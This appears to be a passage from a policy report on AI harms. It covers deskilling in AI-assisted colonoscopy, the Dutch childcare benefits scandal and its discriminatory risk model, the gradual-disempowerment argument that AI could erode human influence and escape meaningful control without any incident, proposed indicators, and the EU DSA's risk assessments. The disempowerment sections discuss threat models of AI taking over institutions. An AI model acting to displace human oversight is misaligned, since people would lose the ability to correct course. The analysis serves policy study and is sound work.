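Registries can supply the data. Pedersen and colleagues used Gastronet, a Norwegian registry that already records what each doctor finds, and the Dutch researchers linked colonoscopies to a national pathology database to see who later developed cancer. But a registry also has to record whether AI was used in each examination. The veterans' study, though large, had no data on this. Adding that field would take little work, and if it is missing, better results with AI could hide worse results without it.

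Detection software can raise the detection rate without making the doctor more careful, so hospitals would also benefit from watching how doctors carry out the examination. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a system that assesses quality from footage of the procedure. A hospital could use such a tool to compare a doctor's technique on days with and without detection software, if it had first checked the tool's accuracy.

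The same concern is older in aviation. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to critics, cite research showing that heavy use of automation weakened airline pilots' manual flying. A pilot who handles an aircraft badly usually notices and can report it to a system like ASRS, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma sees a normal bowel and has nothing to report. Airlines can also test manual flying in a simulator, at no risk to passengers. If a hospital tests its doctors without the software on real patients, and the software does help, some of those patients will get a slightly worse examination so that others are safer when the software fails. Simulated examinations would avoid this, but it is unknown whether they would preserve the skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that there is no established solution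 yet.

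## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could be identified from the tax authority's bills, unlike the patients whose adenomas the Polish doctors may have missed. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families for repayment, treating many of them as fraudsters, and for about ten years the government did not recognise the scale of the problem. Most of the harm came from rules, officials and courts, but people often cite the scandal as a failure of AI because a self-learning model that used nationality helped to choose which applications staff would check.

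### Rules, courts and officials

The Dutch childcare benefit began in 2005. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount later. It covers up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes, so they also have the most to repay if something goes wrong. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag.

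The most damaging rule was the tax authority's own interpretation of the law. In 2009 the authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could reclaim the whole benefit from parents who had not paid their share of the childcare costs. The lawyer recommended judging each case individually and saw room for a proportionate reduction, but thought it was arguable that the law required reclaiming the full amount. The authority chose to reclaim the full amount, and later did the same over missing signatures and other paperwork errors.

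Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays 90%, and a parent pays only €800 of their €1,000 share. If the authority recalculated the benefit from the €9,800 actually paid, the parent would owe it €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe the full €9,000, which they had already spent on childcare.

The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Officials then told ministers that the law left them no choice, although the authority had sought those rulings itself. The law also had no hardship clause. The Council, which advises on bills as well as judging cases, had recommended one in 2004, but the government replied, in effect, that an office handling so many payments had to work mechanically.

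Officials became harsher after 2013, when the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses. The tax authority received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover the same amount by preventing wrongful payments. A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and the authority sometimes stopped benefits for all of an agency's customers before checking any of them individually. Senior officials discussed this as an "80% wrong, 20% right" approach, but the inquiry found no figures to support that ratio.

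Staff could also label a debt as due to "intent or gross negligence". Parents with this label could not get a repayment plan based on their income and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. If they fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. When the government later reviewed a sample, it found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases.

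### What the risk model did

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The tax authority had used the model since 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it scored new ones from 0 to 1 according to how closely they resembled the incorrect ones. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could delay payment and ask the parent for evidence, but they could not see why the model had selected an application.

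One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. The regulator could confirm from documents that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. The indicator was dropped because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator found its use unlawful and discriminatory, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

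### How much of the harm was due to the algorithm

No official source gives the percentage of victims whom the algorithm selected, but it was probably small. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 8,400 in the seven years from 2013 to 2019. Some of these would have contained real errors, and others would have led only to a delay. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The comparison is rough because the tax authority also said it checked all applications scoring above 0.8, which could have meant more than 100 in some months, and because not everyone who came forward was a victim.

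The timing also supports this conclusion. The all-or-nothing rule predated the model and remained in force for more than a year after the model stopped using nationality. The anti-fraud team's group investigations began with suspicions about an agency, not with a parent's risk score. Amnesty International is highly critical of the model but calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

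The model mattered partly because being selected could be the first step towards a ruinous debt. It was also discriminatory whether or not a debt followed. Officials discriminated without the model too, asking in two fraud investigations for a list of all applicants of a particular nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018, and found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers every way the authority selected people, so it does not measure the model's effect.

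### Why the pattern stayed hidden

Each decision looked like a routine recovery of money. Because the authority paid the benefit in advance, it expected to reclaim some of it from many parents every year. One junior minister told the inquiry that she had seen the large repayments as a normal feature of the system. Regular progress reports contained totals and performance targets, but nothing about what happened to families who could not pay.

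The burden of proof fell on the parents. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often received no answer. The authority took far too long to handle objections, and the staff who handled them were not independent enough of those who had made the original decisions. Parents who went to court usually faced unfavourable case law from the Council of State. Each case a parent lost made the authority's actions look more justified, and the authority recorded the victims as cheats.

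An individual parent could not know how many others had been treated the same way. Ministers heard about particular agencies and treated each as a separate problem, and the warnings were often lost when a minister left office. Discrimination was even harder to see, because a foreign parent whose application went to manual review could not tell whether a Dutch parent with the same paperwork would have avoided it.

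### Who exposed it

Lawyers were among the first to see several cases together. Eva González Pérez represented many parents who used the same childminding agency, in a case that the tax authority called CAF 11. The anti-fraud team had found no fraud by the agency, but the authority had stopped the parents' benefits anyway. In 2017 the Council of State condemned how the authority had stopped the benefits but left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

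The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could demand an explanation without first proving that anyone had broken the law. His August 2017 report covered 232 families in the CAF 11 case and recommended compensation. The government treated the case as isolated. A month after the report, it told parliament there was no sign the parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer the minister responsible later called idiotic.

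The tax authority already had a similar warning from Sandra Palmen, then one of its senior legal advisers and now the junior minister in charge of compensation. Her March 2017 memo identified the authority's mistakes and argued for compensating the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament received the full memo only in late 2020.

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking about the evidence for the fraud investigation. In June 2019 their questions led officials to check it, and they found it far too thin. Members of parliament, especially Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed for documents and for an end to forced debt collection. That November an official advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the CAF 11 case, and in December the government abolished the all-or-nothing rule. The inquiry questioned ministers and officials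 under oath and reported in December 2020. The cabinet resigned the following month.

These investigators had an advantage over an AI incident scheme because they began with families in trouble and worked back to the rules, so they did not need to know that an algorithm was involved. But they were slow and depended on persistent people and on an institution that gave misleading answers. The use of nationality came to light separately, after someone tipped off the privacy regulator in April 2017. The AI Incident Database did not help detect the pattern, and its entry includes a press article written after the government had fallen.

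### Whether the EU's reporting duty would have caught it

If the AI Act had been fully in force since 2013, the model would almost certainly have counted as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, so the tax authority might have argued that the model only sorted applications for staff to review. But the exemption does not cover tools that profile individuals, as this model did.

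It is less clear that anything malfunctioned. The model ranked applications by how closely they resembled incorrect ones, as its designers intended, and they had accepted nationality as an input. Its mistakes are also hard to identify. If staff had recorded an application with a missing signature as incorrect, flagging a similar one was correct by the model's standard, and the injustice lay in how the authority then treated the parent.

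A good case for a duty to report would rely on fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance would treat systematic discrimination as reportable, even when a person makes the final decision. The model applied the nationality indicator to every application for at least two and a half years, arguably a large scale. Nobody would have had to trace a family's bankruptcy to the model, because the discrimination was itself an infringement of those rights.

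The authority could have replied that the model worked as planned, so there was no incident or malfunction to report. It could also have pointed out that the indicator was one of dozens and that staff made every decision. The argument for reporting seems stronger, because it would be odd if providers didn't have to report discrimination they had planned. But the wording also allows the authority's argument.

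The tax authority would also have had to report its own incident, because it put the model into service for its own use and so was both provider and deployer. The 15-day deadline would have started when the authority became aware of the incident, for which there are at least four possible dates.

| Date | What the tax authority knew | Would the deadline have started? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 or earlier | Its staff knew that nationality was an input | Doubtful, since they considered it a legitimate indicator |
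| July 2017 | The privacy regulator had asked whether it used nationality to select people for checks | Arguably, since a look at the model's list of indicators would have answered the question |
| April 2019 | Its director admitted that its earlier answer had been wrong or incomplete | Probably |
| July 2020 | The regulator had found the practice discriminatory | Yes |

When the regulator asked in July 2017, the authority wrongly said that it did not use nationality in this way. It probably would not have reported the truth unprompted. A reporting duty in force from 2017 would most likely have produced no report until 2019 or 2020, when journalists and members of parliament were already exposing the scandal.

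Even a prompt report might have achieved little. The obvious remedy was to remove nationality from the model, and when this happened in October 2018, the repayment demands continued. A regulator might have discovered much more by asking what happened to the people the model selected, but the reporting duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.

Other parts of the Act would have been more likely to expose the problem. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had made no assessment of this kind. If it had, it would at least have had to explain in writing why a parent's foreign nationality should count against them.

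### Compensation

In January 2021 the government confirmed a flat payment of €30,000 for each affected parent, with more for those who had lost more. The flat payment spared parents from having to prove their losses first. But according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), sources involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which delayed help for actual victims. The ministry did not explicitly dispute this, but said that no one could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

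Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants everyone entitled to it to receive an offer by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), four in five of them have chosen the same foundation to handle their claims, and it completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet that target.

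An official commission examined what happened to children whom the authorities had taken into care, and its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), describes a disrupted relationship between child and parent as one of the lasting effects. In September 2026 families learned that a promised review of all these children's files would not go ahead for now (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). A court in The Hague has since held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, in a judgment published on 25 November. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the judgment in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

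### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The tax authority still selects cases automatically. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools, as part of a project on preventing discrimination. The regulator was still assessing that plan in February 2026.

Amsterdam tried to design a fair system from the start. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* published an account of Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers left out nationality and gender, and tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often, even though nationality was not one of its inputs.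 The developers reduced this bias by reweighting the training data.

In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, so the city abandoned it. Officials found the bias during a short pilot, without waiting for an applicant to complain, because they had decided beforehand which groups to compare.

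## The argument that people could lose influence gradually, without any incident

The Dutch parents eventually won because lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had enough power to make the government change course. Some researchers think AI could slowly weaken that kind of power everywhere, as institutions come to need people less. This could happen without any incident, because every AI system involved could work as intended. The argument is a forecast, and much more speculative than the harms to chatbot users, patients or Dutch families. It had still reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

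### Structural risk

Writers on AI policy have often divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division directs attention to "the last step in a causal chain". They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects the technology.

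One example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, this constraint helped turn a crisis into a very large war. The trains ran as planned, and nobody had misused the railways.

Structural pressures can also help cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had turned off its emergency brake. The car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting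 the project.

One test of whether a risk is structural is how much it would shrink if a single person or company behaved better. A more careful engineer makes an accident less likely, but in many competitive situations one party's caution would leave the danger about the same, because somebody else would take the same risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

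The categories overlap, as the Uber crash shows, and it is often impossible to say whether malice, incompetence or incentives contributed most. But structural risk explains how careful, law-abiding organisations could together cause a harm that none of them would have to report. The war and the avalanche both still end in an unmistakable event, while the argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on such an event.

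### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental progress in AI could leave people unable to influence the institutions they depend on. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
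2. AI reduces this need. As AI systems do more of the work and thinking, an institution can function with less human labour, consent and participation.
3. Competition rewards the replacement. A company or country that keeps slower and more expensive people in charge of a task will tend to lose ground to one that doesn't, even if its leaders would rather keep them.
4. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. If a government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, it has less reason to listen to workers. It may then pass laws that favour those companies, while AI-generated news and entertainment make the change seem normal.

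"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or change course. It counts this as an existential catastrophe, a term for human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's potential. People might not even survive, since they need food, land and energy that an economy run by AI could put to other uses.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other natural resources. Such governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a fall in a state's dependence on taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so it tests only part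 of the premise.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses "gradual" in a relative sense, comparing it to a "slow" takeoff in AI capabilities, which could still take only a handful of years. It calls the danger a "Phase 2" problem, one that would remain after people had made AI systems do what their developers want and prevented catastrophic misuse.

People might also give up control willingly. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026), some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, an idea that leaders at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving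 a car (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI that completes enough such tasks could eventually govern society.

### Accumulative existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), published a year earlier, gives a related account that distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources to pursue a goal its makers gave it carelessly. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

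Researchers already study most of the disruptions that accumulate as social or ethical problems. Kasirzadeh groups them under the acronym MISTER: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they hear.

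A more resilient society might have repaired the grid and recovered. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain why this one could not. A disturbance in one part of the system spreads to the parts that depend on it. Feedback can then amplify the disturbance, for instance when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more surveillance. As disturbances build up, the system becomes less able to correct itself, and past some threshold a fairly small shock can bring it down.

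The two accounts are often grouped together, but they would look very different to a regulator.

| | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Harms such as manipulation, security breaches and job losses | Institutions' ability to function without people |
| What weakens | Society's capacity to absorb shocks | People's influence over the economy, culture and the state |
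| How it ends | A triggering event, then collapse | Possibly no event, while institutions go on working |
| What incident reports could show | Many of the smaller harms, and the trigger | Possibly nothing |

An incident database would therefore contain parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but as separate entries about deepfakes, data breaches and so on. She calls the underlying difficulty a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed.

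Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

### Whether people could still correct course

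The most obvious objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people would keep their legal powers. Directors of a company run mostly by AI would still answer to its shareholders. Voters could elect a government that taxed the company and shared out the money, and courts could strike down unlawful decisions, whether people or AI had made them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can keep their formal powers while losing real influence. It predicts that institutions which treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will gradually remove it, leaving people with votes that no longer decide much. People may also lose the understanding they need to use their powers. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough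 to know what is happening.

This reply is more convincing for obscure administrative decisions than for changes that people can easily see. Voters would notice mass unemployment, and politicians would have strong reasons to respond while votes still counted. Future influence also has to be compared with the influence people have now, which is far from complete. In a liberal democracy today, a majority that wanted a particular data centre shut down might not get its way.

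Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for treating society as a passive recipient of technology. He says they include feedback that worsens the risk but none that slows it, and give little attention to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

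He is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself diminishes, not that it never existed. His historical examples also only partly support him. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. If governments with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues assume, that would be a reason to expect resistance to succeed less in future.

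Jedlička's critique is stronger on differences between countries. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. One region might therefore preserve people's influence while another lost it. That makes a global and permanent loss less likely, although competition could push cautious countries to follow the others. If Jedlička is right about conflict, the process would also produce many visible events, such as strikes and riots. People would see from these that something was wrong, even if no AI incident scheme recorded them.

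### Past automation and normal technology

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and ordinary people gained political influence over much of that time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this more optimistic view. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, with people remaining in control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of reorganising businesses around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

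On this view, people would have time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But slow adoption does not remove the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves take the risks of inequality and concentrated power seriously.

Whether people gradually lose influence depends mainly on how completely AI can replace them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks but left people indispensable for others, so workers who lost one kind of bargaining power could often gain another. If AI always needs human partners for important work, people will keep much of their influence. If it becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything, including supervising other AI systems, this history is a poor guide. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders by late 2026 that superintelligence was imminent. Such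 breakthroughs make broad replacement more plausible, though the ability to prove theorems doesn't show that an AI system can do very different work, such as running a welfare office.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are too unreliable to take over the world, but he finds this only partly reassuring. Waymo's cars became reliable by starting inside clearly marked areas of suburban Phoenix, with new roads and sunny weather. Skorburg expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and this worries him more than an AI rebellion. An office that standardises its forms and rules so that an AI system can process them may make fewer mistakes, but it may also leave staff less room to recognise unusual cases, as many of the Dutch parents needed them to do.

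### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Some AI safety researchers doubt that people would lose influence if each person had a capable AI system that faithfully pursued their interests. Such a system could warn its user that they were losing influence, vote their shares sensibly and negotiate on their behalf. These researchers find it hard to see why people would drift into a situation that almost nobody wanted if nearly everyone asked for good advice and received it.

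Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to keep people from losing influence. A system that does what an employer wants will help the employer replace staff, and each employer may be acting sensibly given what its competitors do. The staff may have excellent AI advisers too, but advice doesn't give them anything the employer needs. An AI system that obeys the law might also refuse to help people overturn a political order that no longer serves them.

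Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, describe how individual effects could contribute to this larger process. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster or more capable, even if their work reflects human values less well. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value.

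Aligned AI would probably help most where people are ignorant or careless. It would help less where everyone sees the problem but anyone who acted alone would fall behind, although AI negotiators might make agreements between competitors easier to reach and enforce. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody, themselves included, has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Whether the claim can be tested

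Almost any trend could seem to support the argument. A believer can say that people who adopt AI enthusiastically are giving up control, and that competition will wear down those who resist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

Researchers can test some of the premises, however. They could check whether governments respond less to public opinion as a smaller share of their revenue comes from wages, or whether organisations that replace staff with AI can return to human staff when they want to. If governments stayed as responsive while AI took over a large share of work, that would seriously weaken the argument. Nobody can test whether the loss of influence would be permanent until it is too late to act on the answer. It seems reasonable to treat the smaller claims as hypotheses worth investigating, and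 the catastrophe as a possibility whose probability nobody can yet estimate reliably.

### Why thresholds and incident reports would miss it

Suppose a city's benefits office makes 50,000 decisions a year, and its staff get 4% of them wrong. Each year the office hands another 5,000 of these decisions to an AI system that gets 2% wrong. After ten years, annual errors have fallen from 2,000 to 1,000, and the AI system makes every decision. A regulator who relied on incident reports would see a steady improvement, and many applicants would indeed be better off. But the reports wouldn't show who could now change the office's policy, or whether anyone still knew how to do the work.

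Tests for dangerous capabilities would not help either, because they measure what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The office could use the same harmless model in the tenth year as in the first, but rely on it more. And nothing would have happened that came near the catastrophic-risk thresholds in laws like California's.

The EU's Code of Practice names loss of control as a systemic risk. But a benefits office that relied on an AI model would still have control in the Code's sense, because it could shut the model down at any time. The office would not do so, because it would have no practical alternative and could not pay benefits without the model.

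*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about gradual loss of control in general, which it does not trace to a single AI agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their work can still meet their needs. Developers have little control over either, even if they test their models before release.

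### What proposed indicators would measure

Two formal models from 2026 try to define a loss of influence precisely enough to measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified notation, its index is

disempowerment at time *t* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with adviser, at time *t*)]

Here *V*(alone) is the value the person could have attained at the start with no adviser. The other term is the expected value of the outcome from time *t*, given how the person and the adviser have actually behaved. Both values are measured by the person's original goals. If someone could have secured an outcome worth 100 alone and can now expect only 85, the index is 15. A benevolent adviser lowers the index by raising the expected value.

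The model covers people whose goals stay the same while their power to achieve them shrinks. Cases in which the adviser changes what people want are left for future work. Those cases may be harder to judge, because someone whose goals have changed might be satisfied. The index also requires an estimate of how the person would have done without the adviser, which nobody can observe directly. Studies of emotional dependence on chatbots have the same problem when they lack a comparison group.

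*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, focuses on groups instead of individuals. It recommends tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. In collective choice theory, these are groups that can settle a question if their members agree.

Counting the all-human groups that can still decide a question could be more informative than counting how many people AI systems have replaced. In an invented example, a committee of five decides by majority, so any three members can settle a question. There are ten possible groups of three, all of them all-human when every member is human. If an AI system takes one seat, four all-human groups remain. If AI systems take two seats, one remains, and if they take three, none do. Each step replaces one member and none looks catastrophic, but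 after the third, people can no longer outvote the AI systems. Real institutions are harder to measure this way, because a human member who always follows an AI system's recommendation would still count as human.

Other proposals use broader statistics. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite measure of how power is shifting among the groups that build AI, use it or are affected by it. Any composite depends on the weights its designers choose, and people who disagree about what power is will choose different weights.

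One possible measure of people's influence is the share of national income that goes to workers, since wages are one measure of how much an economy needs people. *Modeling Ghost GDP*, a summary of research on AI and financial risk, puts labour's share of US nonfarm output at 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. That fits the argument, but the share started falling long before chatbots existed. It also measures only income, and people without wages can still have political influence, for example by voting in retirement.

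Figures for AI adoption are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, because they might just be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social science studies of how people use AI in a particular job or sector. For example, an interviewer could ask programmers how often they reject the AI's suggestions and whether they could explain the code to someone else.

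*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small reductions in their control over military systems until they had already ceded authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, with methods like those used in forecasting. Kasirzadeh similarly wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know what level of change was dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for these tipping points as an open research problem.

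Moon and Boudreaux's other recommendation, that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed, avoids some of these problems. To be able to restore it, organisations must keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and forums for deliberation. The benefits office could test this by having its staff decide a sample of cases each year without the AI system, much as researchers have proposed testing doctors without detection software. If the staff took three times as long as they had the year before, the office would have evidence that it was losing this ability, even though no incident had occurred.

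## The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks

A benefits office probably won't test how its staff perform without AI every year unless someone requires it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess each year what harms their services cause or could foreseeably cause, whether or not an incident has occurred. Lawmakers mainly had social media, online shops and search engines in mind, but the duty also covers AI. The feeds on TikTok and Instagram are AI systems that choose what each person sees next, and in August 2026 the European Commission extended the duty to ChatGPT.

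### The yearly cycle

The Act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about one resident in ten. Article 34 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from their design, functioning or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and the company's use of data affect each risk, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

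Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Under Article 37, the company must pay for an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the company must correct them, document what it did and be evaluated again, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains. The company must also publish its risk assessments and audit reports, though it may remove confidential information.

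Article 40 lets officially vetted outside researchers request data from a company to study systemic risks or check whether its safeguards work. It also gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. The Commission supervises the very large services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act also allows the Commission to act in response to events. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the Commission can order these companies to take particular measures in a crisis affecting public security or public health.

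### Risks instead of reportable events

Prighter's *Article 34* reproduces most of the list of risks that every company must assess. In summary, they are:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

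The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, and California's SB 53 mostly does the same. The duty to report begins once one of those results has happened. The DSA instead lists subjects that a company has to investigate, so the company may have to account for a harm that has no date, no malfunction behind it and no known victim. For example, a feed that keeps people watching longer than they meant to is probably working as its engineers intended, but Article 34 expressly covers risks that come from a service's design.

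Causes still matter under the DSA, but the company has to assess whether a feature makes a harm more likely across all its users. It doesn't have to prove what caused any one person's loss, which was the difficulty with the hypothetical credit model.

Of the subjects on the DSA's list, civic discourse is the furthest from what an incident law covers. If public debate in a country gets worse, citizens lose something that none of them owned individually, and this loss does not clearly fit any of the AI Act's four kinds of harm. The DSA's list does not mention friendships, though a company would have to consider isolation if it seriously affected users' mental well-being.

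This breadth makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the DSA never defines systemic risk, whereas the AI Act does and ties the term to the most capable AI models. The DSA instead gives a non-exhaustive list of risks and uses a service's reach to decide which companies must assess them. Reach is a crude measure of the potential for slow harm. A companion app with five million European users who each talked to it for three hours a day would not have to assess its risks under Article 34, but a search engine with 50 million who each used it for a minute a month would.

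### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

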